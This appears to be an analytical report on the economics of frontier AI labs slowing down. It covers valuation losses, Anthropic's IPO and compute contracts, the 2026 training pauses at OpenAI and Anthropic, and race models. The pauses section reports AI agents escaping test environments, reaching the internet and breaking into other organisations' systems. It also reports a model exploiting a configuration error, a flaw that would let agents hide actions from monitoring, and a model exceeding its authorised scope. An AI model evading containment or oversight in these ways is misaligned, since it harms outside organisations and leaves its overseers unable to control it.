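How much value a lab loses by falling behind depends mostly on what investors think they are buying. Suppose they think they are buying a share of a future market that will be just as large and profitable if the lab gets there six months late. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar that arrives six months late is worth about 95 cents (1/1.10^0.5). The lab would lose about 5% of its value, or roughly $70 billion if it was worth $1.5 trillion.

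That estimate assumes the lab's costs are also delayed by six months, but computing contracts have fixed dates. Anthropic expected to incur costs of $451.6 billion under its contracts by the end of 2030, an average of about $54 billion every six months. If it had to pay for an extra half-year of capacity before the delayed revenue arrived, the loss would rise to about $124 billion, or 8%.

Anthropic's revenue run rate was $14 billion in mid-February 2026 and over $65 billion at the end of July. A company on the same path but five and a half months behind would have had a run rate of only $14 billion at the end of July, 78% less. If investors paid a fixed multiple of current revenue, at May's ratio of 20.5, that company would have been worth about $290 billion instead of $1.3 trillion.

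The two answers differ so much because the first depends on the discount rate and the second on the growth rate. A discount rate of 10% a year reduces the value of money by about 0.8% for each month of waiting. Anthropic's run rate was growing by about 32% a month, so each month of lag greatly reduced current revenue. The gap narrows as growth slows. From July to October the run rate grew by about 8% a month, and at that pace a lab six months behind would have about 36% less revenue.

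Investors' behaviour in early 2026 was closer to the second assumption. If they had already known how large Anthropic's business would become, its valuation should have risen by about 3% between February and May, because the profits were three and a half months nearer, but it rose by 154%. Investors evidently concluded from strong sales that the market was larger than they had thought, or that Anthropic would win more of it.

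But a late lab would probably lose less than 78%, because investors would also learn from its rival's success how much customers were willing to pay. This may be one reason OpenAI's valuation kept rising after Anthropic overtook it.

Neither calculation accounts for customers who never come back. If the slip also reduced the lab's eventual market by a tenth, the loss under the first assumption would rise from 5% to 14%. OpenAI's recovery in 2026 suggests that a lab can regain most of its lost business if it can afford to keep developing new models.

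A low valuation can do lasting damage to a lab even if investors are wrong, because the lab has to sell shares at that price. Anthropic gave up 6.7% of the company for $65 billion in May. At a valuation of $290 billion, it would have given up over 22%. A lab that expects to raise money soon therefore has a reason to release its next model before the funding round.

### Anthropic's registration statement

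A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and filed a public version on 26 October. Boston 25 News counted 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing.

Some of these risks give Anthropic reasons to hurry. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply it with computing capacity but also sell competing models. Anthropic warned that they might favour their own products in pricing, placement or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic's main plan for staying ahead is to use AI to build better AI, which thezvi calls "closing the loop". It told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Losing key staff is another listed risk, and they are easier to keep while their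 shares are rising.

Other risks give Anthropic reason to be careful. It said its models could develop too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures, and that AI's contribution to its own research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It warned that this could lead to accidents, regulation and a damaged reputation. A serious accident at another lab could also hurt Anthropic's business by turning the public and governments against AI.

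*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had delayed releases and limited access to some models so that safety measures could keep up. The company also said it could not guarantee that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He thinks the filing understates both the danger and what Anthropic is willing to give up for safety. The filing therefore warned shareholders that safety work might delay a model, but it gave no clear rule for when it would.

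Gan calculates from the accounts in the filing that serving paying customers took up at most 38% of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in those six months, serving paying customers cost at most $2.4 billion, or about 15% of revenue.

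Anthropic said that demand for its computing capacity had historically exceeded supply, so it could have earned more immediately by moving capacity from research to customers. Gan infers that the company values using this capacity for research more than the revenue it would bring in, partly because it wants to stay ahead of its rivals. Management was evidently free to give up sales, but it used much of the capacity this kept for research to develop more capable models rather than to make existing ones safer.

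The net loss in Anthropic's IPO filing is misleading because most of it came from accounting charges. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, including about $72 billion in charges on convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are debts that can turn into shares, so they became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose.

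### The listing and who controls the company

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq under the symbol ANT since 19 November 2026. The company set the offer price at $83 the day before, above its expected range of $70 to $78, Moran reported. The sale of 980 million shares raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

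Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). If the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, the closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion.

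The offering was a record sale of shares, even though it came after a quarter in which Anthropic's growth slowed and its models lost ground to OpenAI's. Thezvi estimates from prediction markets that that quarter's revenue figures lowered Anthropic's expected value by only about 4%. He thinks investors already knew about the company's weak period, so the fall doesn't reflect the full effect of that period.

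Anthropic's new shareholders have little formal power. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues, and the founders decide together how to cast those votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has its own shares, which let it elect a majority of the board. The public buys Class A shares, which carry votes, while Google and Amazon receive non-voting shares.

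The trust's power is limited too. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule it with the employees' support, and it will take charge only after enough founders have left. He thinks it is well suited to governing a company but wasn't designed to make AI safe.

### How computing contracts can threaten solvency

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explained that a lab reduces its profit margin if it buys more computing capacity than its customers need, and may lose customers to a rival if it buys too little to serve them. Long contracts make buying too much far riskier.

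Suppose a lab has revenue of $50 billion a year and expects a new model to double it. It signs contracts for $50 billion of computing a year and has $20 billion of other annual costs, so it expects an annual profit of $30 billion. If the model is six months late, the lab still earns $50 billion a year but spends $70 billion, so it loses $10 billion during the delay. A lab without enough cash or willing lenders to cover the loss could go bankrupt even if its technology is only a few months behind.

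Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

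The SpaceX contracts are less rigid because Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice. This protects Anthropic if growth slows, since $3.1 billion a month is about a third of the average bill it expects through 2030. But the original agreements, from May 2026, gave SpaceX the same right, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX also develops Grok, so such a clause could let a competitor withdraw capacity when Anthropic needs it.

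Anthropic has enough cash to survive a long period of slow growth. It held about $132 billion in June and expected to receive about $79 billion from its public offering in November, not counting a private placement, Hindustan Times reported. If its revenue stayed at October's rate of $81 billion a year and its contracts cost an average of $108 billion a year, it would fall short by about $27 billion a year before other costs. Those costs ran at $16 billion a year in the first half of 2026, and including them at that rate brings the annual shortfall to $43 billion. The cash from June and the offering would cover that for almost five years, or for less than three if revenue halved.

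These figures are rough because contract payments will vary from year to year and Anthropic's other costs will probably grow. They suggest that a six-month slip would not bankrupt the company by itself. A longer decline could, especially if investors lost interest in AI at the same time. Anthropic could also default before it ran out of money. It warned in its filing that slower growth would increase the risk of defaults under its financing agreements, and its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, according to thezvi.

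Suppliers and lenders share some of the risk of overbuilding. Epoch AI describes a company that holds a chip lease, the racks of chips and the debt that pays for them. Lenders expect to provide about $24 billion by summer 2027, in roughly 16 stages as the equipment arrives. The chips serve as collateral in a default, and the chip company Broadcom must provide support under set conditions, up to a fixed amount.

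A lab in trouble could also use its research capacity to serve more paying customers. This would bring in money quickly if demand was strong, but it would delay the next model, so the lab might fall further behind.

### OpenAI's postponed offering

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had also submitted a confidential S-1. It had not decided when to go public and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*. On 12 September, Altman ruled out an offering that year. He called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" because OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. On 29 September, he said the company would not race to go public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to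 Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026).

Safety was probably not the only reason. According to Business Today's *2026 public debut*, the New York Times had reported in June, when SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply, that OpenAI might wait until 2027 to go public. In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. Altman's statement in September therefore ruled out an earlier offering but did little to change the existing plan.

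OpenAI could afford to wait, even though it had lost $39 billion in 2025. Friar pointed out that it had raised $122 billion in March, enough to cover almost three years of operating losses at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Private investors were still willing to discuss new funding, and Bloomberg reported talks at a $1.4 trillion valuation on the day Altman repeated his position. The postponement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a large financial loss for safety.

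Altman and Amodei both called for slower AI development on 12 September, but they chose differently about going public. Altman suggested that staying private would make it easier to put safety first. When Anthropic listed ten weeks later, Amodei said the listing strengthened its finances and therefore its resolve to do the right thing, according to Hindustan Times. Each argument suited the speaker's own company. A private company avoids the daily pressure of a share price, but if it runs at a loss it still has to persuade investors to keep funding it.

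### Whether investors can make a lab hurry

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors have bet on speed and will not let labs slow down. It cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Labs can't recover what they have already spent on capacity, and the rest of the investment depends on rapid growth. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

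These arguments are about incentives, and Rosenbacke and colleagues give no example of an investor overruling a lab's decision to delay a model. That would be hard at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote public shareholders on ordinary matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit.

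Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price range, even though investors could not control the company and Amodei had called publicly for a slowdown two months earlier. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors would discount the shares because of Anthropic's public benefit status, and PitchBook (2026) had treated founder control and the trust's role as open questions for the company's valuation. Investors either accepted that the founders might delay a model or didn't expect a delay long enough to matter.

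Voting control protects the founders' decisions, whether careful or not. The founders told investors that the business depended on using AI to improve AI, so they may have their own reasons to move fast. They also can't use their votes to make anyone buy the company's next shares or to release it from its computing contracts.

Liability gives shareholders a reason to want caution. Moran reports that advocacy organisations have sued Anthropic and other AI developers, alleging that the developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A six-month delay that costs about 5% of a company's value is worthwhile for shareholders if it reduces the chance of a company-ending disaster by more than five percentage points.

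A delay can be worthwhile for society at a much lower level of risk than for shareholders. Suppose a disaster would cause $10 trillion of damage, and a six-month delay would make it one percentage point less likely. The delay would prevent $100 billion of expected damage at a cost of $70 billion. But shareholders in a $1.5 trillion company can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected saving is only $15 billion, and they would do better to release the model on time.

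Anthropic's founders can most easily resist such pressure while the company has plenty of cash and customers want its models. If Anthropic fell behind other labs for a long time, the founders would still have the same votes, but they might need new money from investors who wanted the next model released quickly.

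## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter saying that competition was too intense for any lab to slow down alone. Less than a month later OpenAI paused part of its work anyway, and Anthropic stopped some of its own that summer. Both companies were responding to incidents in which AI agents reached the internet when they shouldn't have during testing or training, and in some cases broke into other organisations' systems.

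### What each company stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from how well each attempt scores. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was moving resources to safety at the same time. The pause can't have delayed GPT-6 Astra by much, because OpenAI began releasing it in the first days of September.

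According to Axios, Anthropic said four days before OpenAI's announcement that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest report. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. For several weeks, it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings for training models.

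OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and its internal use of frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. Some of these weaknesses let agents move between systems and reach the internet. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that one flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much popular web software uses. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses before training resumed.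 This suggests that even a short pause can make a lab safer if the lab knows what it wants to check.

On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

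On the eve of its September developer conference, OpenAI also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* added that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

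Anthropic's longest delay came later. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company was delaying the training of its next model. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, would begin in January instead of November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quoted Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

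Anthropic also began moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That is only about 2% of its workforce, but most of the technical staff who had already moved came from the teams that make its models more capable. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) noted that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

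| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or postponed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for release of its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
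| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If all its progress had stopped for that long, it would have fallen about one point behind on Epoch AI's index at the usual pace, compared with 7 to 8 points for a six-month lag. On the same assumption, Anthropic's six-week pause would put it less than two points behind. OpenAI kept selling its existing models during both pauses and began releasing GPT-6 Astra between them. It also released GPT-6.1 Sol, so its customers never experienced anything close to a six-month lag.

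### The employees' letter

In the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. They did not ask any company to stop. The tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, as Fortune (2026) explained.

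By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, including 533 Anthropic employees, the largest group, and 330 from OpenAI. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among them. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported. Managers who could have ordered a slowdown at their own companies therefore endorsed the claim that no company could risk slowing down alone.

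The AI Daily Brief collected objections from critics, including that the labs wanted rules that would suit them, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work they could in theory stop themselves. OpenAI's August pause partly supported the last objection. But the signatories had in mind a slowdown much longer than two weeks, and nothing that summer tested whether a lab could withstand one.

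### Amodei's essay and its three steps

On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

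Amodei did not want labs to halt training. He proposed three steps, which they need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
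3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it can take without delaying any training runs. Amodei left the slowdown to the second and third steps, which depend on other companies and governments.

His reason was partly commercial. He wrote that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", could make AI's risks more acute, and that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". If a lab that is eight weeks ahead of another stops alone for six weeks, its lead shrinks to two weeks, but if both stop, it stays eight weeks ahead. Coordination therefore removes most of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, but it also protects whichever lab is in front.

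Antitrust law may prevent a coordinated pause, because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this problem in June, after Anthropic first suggested such a pause. Amodei wanted the government to grant antitrust waivers. Altman answered the next day that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since a company can slow its own work without breaking antitrust law and needs permission only to agree on a slowdown with its rivals.

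Amodei returned to the commercial question in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He admitted to a tension in Anthropic's strategy of leading by example, because the example is more powerful if Anthropic is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought that Anthropic sometimes did the right thing when that required a sacrifice and sometimes didn't.

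### Replies and suspicions

Altman agreed with Amodei the day the essay came out and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI on the same terms. He said shifting the company's focus to safety would have drawbacks but would be worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also backed a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg, who said Meta had already delayed Muse, saw no need for labs to slow down together.

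Other people suspected a business motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that competition was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he remarked that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay the offering. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reported that some sceptics instead suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of having financial reasons to put off going public and presenting them as safety concerns. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that readings of the essay ranged from a marketing ploy to a proposal far too weak for the danger.

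Self-interest explains Anthropic's support for a joint slowdown better than it explains its rivals' support. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down together. OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue and Musk's company was far behind both, so an agreement that froze the order would have hurt them, yet they also supported one. Their support is only weak evidence against the suspicion of self-interest, because they expressed it on social media, which didn't commit them to anything.

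Whether the evaluators can hold a lab to its promises matters more than whether its leaders are sincere. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objected that those supervisors have power because the government can impose serious penalties, which an evaluator such as METR can't do. By late autumn, thezvi judged that the labs were doing something useful by letting evaluators in but had not delivered full employee-level access, partly because they wanted to protect trade secrets. Competition can therefore limit evaluators' access, even though granting it doesn't slow the labs down.

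It is also hard to agree on what should slow down. In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested that all labs accept a common ceiling on capability until they could monitor their models better. One way to measure capability would be perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text.

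Perplexity would be a poor measure on its own. Labs use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and a lab can make a model more capable after pre-training without changing its pre-training perplexity. Pachocki therefore wanted to use several measures together. A lab that is behind has a strong incentive to argue for whichever measure shows that it still has room to grow.

### Customers, revenue and rivals

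Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the two labs' promises to slow down worried some of the start-ups that buy from them. A start-up that builds on Claude or GPT often relies on the next model to improve its own product, so a slowdown can hurt it even if it has no better supplier to move to. But payment data show no rush of customers leaving. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid OpenAI held steady from September to October, while Anthropic's share rose by one percentage point.

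OpenAI's share was flat in October, which may still be significant because it had been rising quickly since the spring. The training pauses are an unlikely cause, since they took no products off the market. The loss of GPT-6.1 Astra is a more likely one, because customers would otherwise have had a new flagship to try that month. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also went on sale in the first half of October, and the effect of OpenAI's July price cut may have been fading. One month of data isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

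Revenue kept growing at both companies. OpenAI's run rate rose by roughly a quarter between August and September, and Anthropic's rose by about as much between the end of July and the end of October. Investors didn't seem alarmed by OpenAI's September pause, since the company was seeking money at a much higher valuation while the pause was still in force. The price of Anthropic's record offering can't reflect investors' reaction to its own delay, because Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the shares began trading.

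OpenAI had already lost several senior safety staff when it paused in August. Besides Johannes Heidecke and Joshua Achiam, Axios named Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. If the pause persuaded other worried researchers to stay, as Andrew Freedman suggested it would, it may have helped OpenAI more than it hurt the company.

Google made the most progress during these months. It announced Argon the day before OpenAI resumed training, and four weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on Artificial Analysis' index. Google had been working on its new models for much longer than 11 days, so a pause of that length at one rival can't explain this progress.

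### Could they have stopped for longer?

OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the strict version of the claim that no lab can slow down alone. OpenAI announced its August pause just after Anthropic had said it didn't need one. Anthropic's November delay didn't depend on a matching delay at OpenAI either. A few hours after Amodei announced it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, which is not the same as postponing a training run.

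The August pauses overlapped, which may have made each company less afraid of falling behind. But neither company made its pause conditional on the other's, and Google kept releasing models. The pauses' short length and limited scope matter much more than their overlap. Both labs could keep selling their existing models, so a customer deciding whether to leave would have seen almost no difference.

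The labs also had commercial reasons to stop. Another attack by OpenAI's agents could have brought lawsuits and government restrictions, and OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about its agents' unauthorised activity. If Zuckerberg is right that customers avoid agents that ignore instructions, GPT-6.1 Astra might also have sold badly. In either case, stopping may have cost OpenAI less than carrying on.

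The pauses did not end the rivalry. In early September, between OpenAI's two pauses, its researchers set an internal model to work on a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved one. They celebrated the result as a victory in the race, Hindustan Times reported. Freedman expected market pressure to help determine how long the labs' caution would last. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more hopeful. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, so a pause need not have a fixed length.

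Anthropic's November delay is the strongest evidence that a lab can choose to slow down. It was longer than OpenAI's pauses and followed no particular incident. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. But when Anthropic chose to delay, it had the highest revenue of any specialist AI lab and had recently raised more than $80 billion, so the delay is weak evidence of what a lab would do if it were already behind.

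Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Extending it for several months while OpenAI and Google trained new models would be a much harder test than Anthropic or OpenAI faced in 2026.

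## Economic models of racing labs

No frontier lab has paused work on its own for six months, so nobody has observed what it would lose by doing so. Economists have instead built mathematical models in which labs weigh speed against danger. They can use these models to work out under what conditions competition would make labs careless, but not to estimate how much business a real lab would lose.

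### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two labs, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or to hurry, and earn the following amounts in billions of dollars:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| A hurries | A 70, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to hurry. If B is careful, A earns more by hurrying (70 instead of 50). If B hurries, A still earns more by hurrying (40 instead of 20). The same is true for B, so both hurry and earn 40, although each would have earned 50 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues that describes competition over AI safety as one.

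Rivalry alone doesn't create the dilemma. If A earned only 45 by hurrying while B was careful, perhaps because an accident would hurt both labs, A would do better to be careful too. It would still hurry if it expected B to hurry. The labs could therefore end up both careful or both hurrying, depending on what each expected of the other.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled a race in which each team decides once how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. As an illustration, suppose cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2, but also raises the risk of a disaster, which would leave everyone with nothing, from 10% to 20%. A team that values only its own victory will cut corners, because it can expect 40% of the prize that way (1/2 × 0.8) and only 30% by being careful (1/3 × 0.9).

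The answer changes if the team doesn't mind losing so much. If a rival's victory is worth half as much to the team as its own, both choices are worth 60% of the prize. If it's worth more than half, the team does better to be careful. This is why Armstrong and colleagues found that enmity between teams can make a disaster more likely.

### The payoff in Gan's model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) built a quantitative model of a race between labs. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

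A lab that spends more on capability research finishes sooner, but not in proportion. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so a slower lab reaches each stage with more chips. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the finish from 18 months to only about 22.

Gan adds up the monthly risk of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI across the whole race. This total is the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). An *H* of 1.39 gives a 75% probability. A slower race usually has a lower *H*, because safety researchers learn more before the most dangerous AI arrives.

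A lab's payoff is the product of three terms:

*U* = e^(−average *H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*)

- e^(−average *H*) is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe. Gan averages *H* over all *N* labs, so each lab contributes one *N*th of the danger. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of them all.
- e^(−*rT*) reduces the value of money that arrives later. *T* is the month in which the lab finishes, and *r* is the discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month.
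- *B* is what the lab's business is worth even if it loses the contest. Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and *p* is the lab's probability of winning it.

The probability of winning depends on when each lab finishes:

*p* = e^(−*κT*) ÷ (the sum of e^(−*κT*) for all the labs)

The parameter *κ* (kappa) sets how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^*κ*. If *κ* is zero, the prize is awarded by lottery and speed doesn't help. If *κ* is very large, the first lab to finish almost certainly wins. A value in between describes a market where a lead helps but customers may later move to a rival's model.

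### A six-month lag in the contest

Gan uses a *κ* of 0.075 a month. Suppose one of three labs finishes six months after the other two, which finish together. Its weight in the contest is e^(−0.075 × 6), or 0.64, against 1 for each rival. Its chance of winning is 0.64 ÷ 2.64, or about 24%, instead of the 33% it would have if all three finished together. Each rival's chance rises to about 38%.

Shorter lags reduce a lab's chance of winning much less. A lab six weeks behind would still have a 31% chance, and one a year behind would have a 17% chance. A lab six months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would have a 44% chance, so even with that lead it would be more likely to lose than to win.

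Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times *B*. A lab level with its rivals can expect 2*B* (3 × 0.333 + 1), while a lab six months behind can expect about 1.73*B*. If the risk of catastrophe stays the same, six months of discounting brings the total loss to about 15%. This loss is between the 5% and 78% from two simple valuations of Anthropic after a six-month slip.

### Why labs go faster than they would together

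Gan works out how fast the labs race by asking when a lab would gain nothing by finishing slightly earlier. The answer depends on how much the cumulative hazard falls if all the labs finish one month later. He calls this amount the value of a month, *V*.

1. **Danger.** If one lab finishes a month earlier, the industry's hazard rises by *V*/*N*, because that lab accounts for one *N*th of the danger.
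2. **Time.** The lab gains *r* because its money arrives a month sooner.
3. **The prize.** Finishing a month earlier raises the lab's chance of winning by *κp*(1 − *p*). When the labs are level, *p* is 1/*N*, so the increase is *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying it by the prize, Π, and dividing by what the lab already expects, Π/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional gain of *κ*(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here the small π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + *NB*).

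The lab stops speeding up when the extra danger equals the two gains:

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition:

***V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)π**

With three labs and a prize worth half the industry's value, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A lab will accept another month of delay only if each month would reduce the whole industry's hazard by at least that much. If the risk of catastrophe is 75% and every lab waits a month, a reduction of that size lowers the risk to about 73%.

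If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, the labs finish together and none gains or loses a chance at the prize. A joint decision also counts all of the danger instead of a third of it. Under such a rule, the labs should keep slowing down until *V* equals *r*, or 0.25% a month. Racing labs therefore demand 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as they would if they decided together.

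| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

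In the model, three racing labs finish in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The rule cuts capability research to almost nothing, but computing power would have grown about 2,900-fold by month 69, so even 0.06% of it would exceed all the computing power the lab had at the start.

A lab that slows down alone achieves far less. If only one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. By Gan's formulas, the careful lab would finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff would drop by about a fifth, even after accounting for the lower risk of catastrophe. In this model, a lab can be worse off if it stops alone, even if it believes that racing will probably end in catastrophe.

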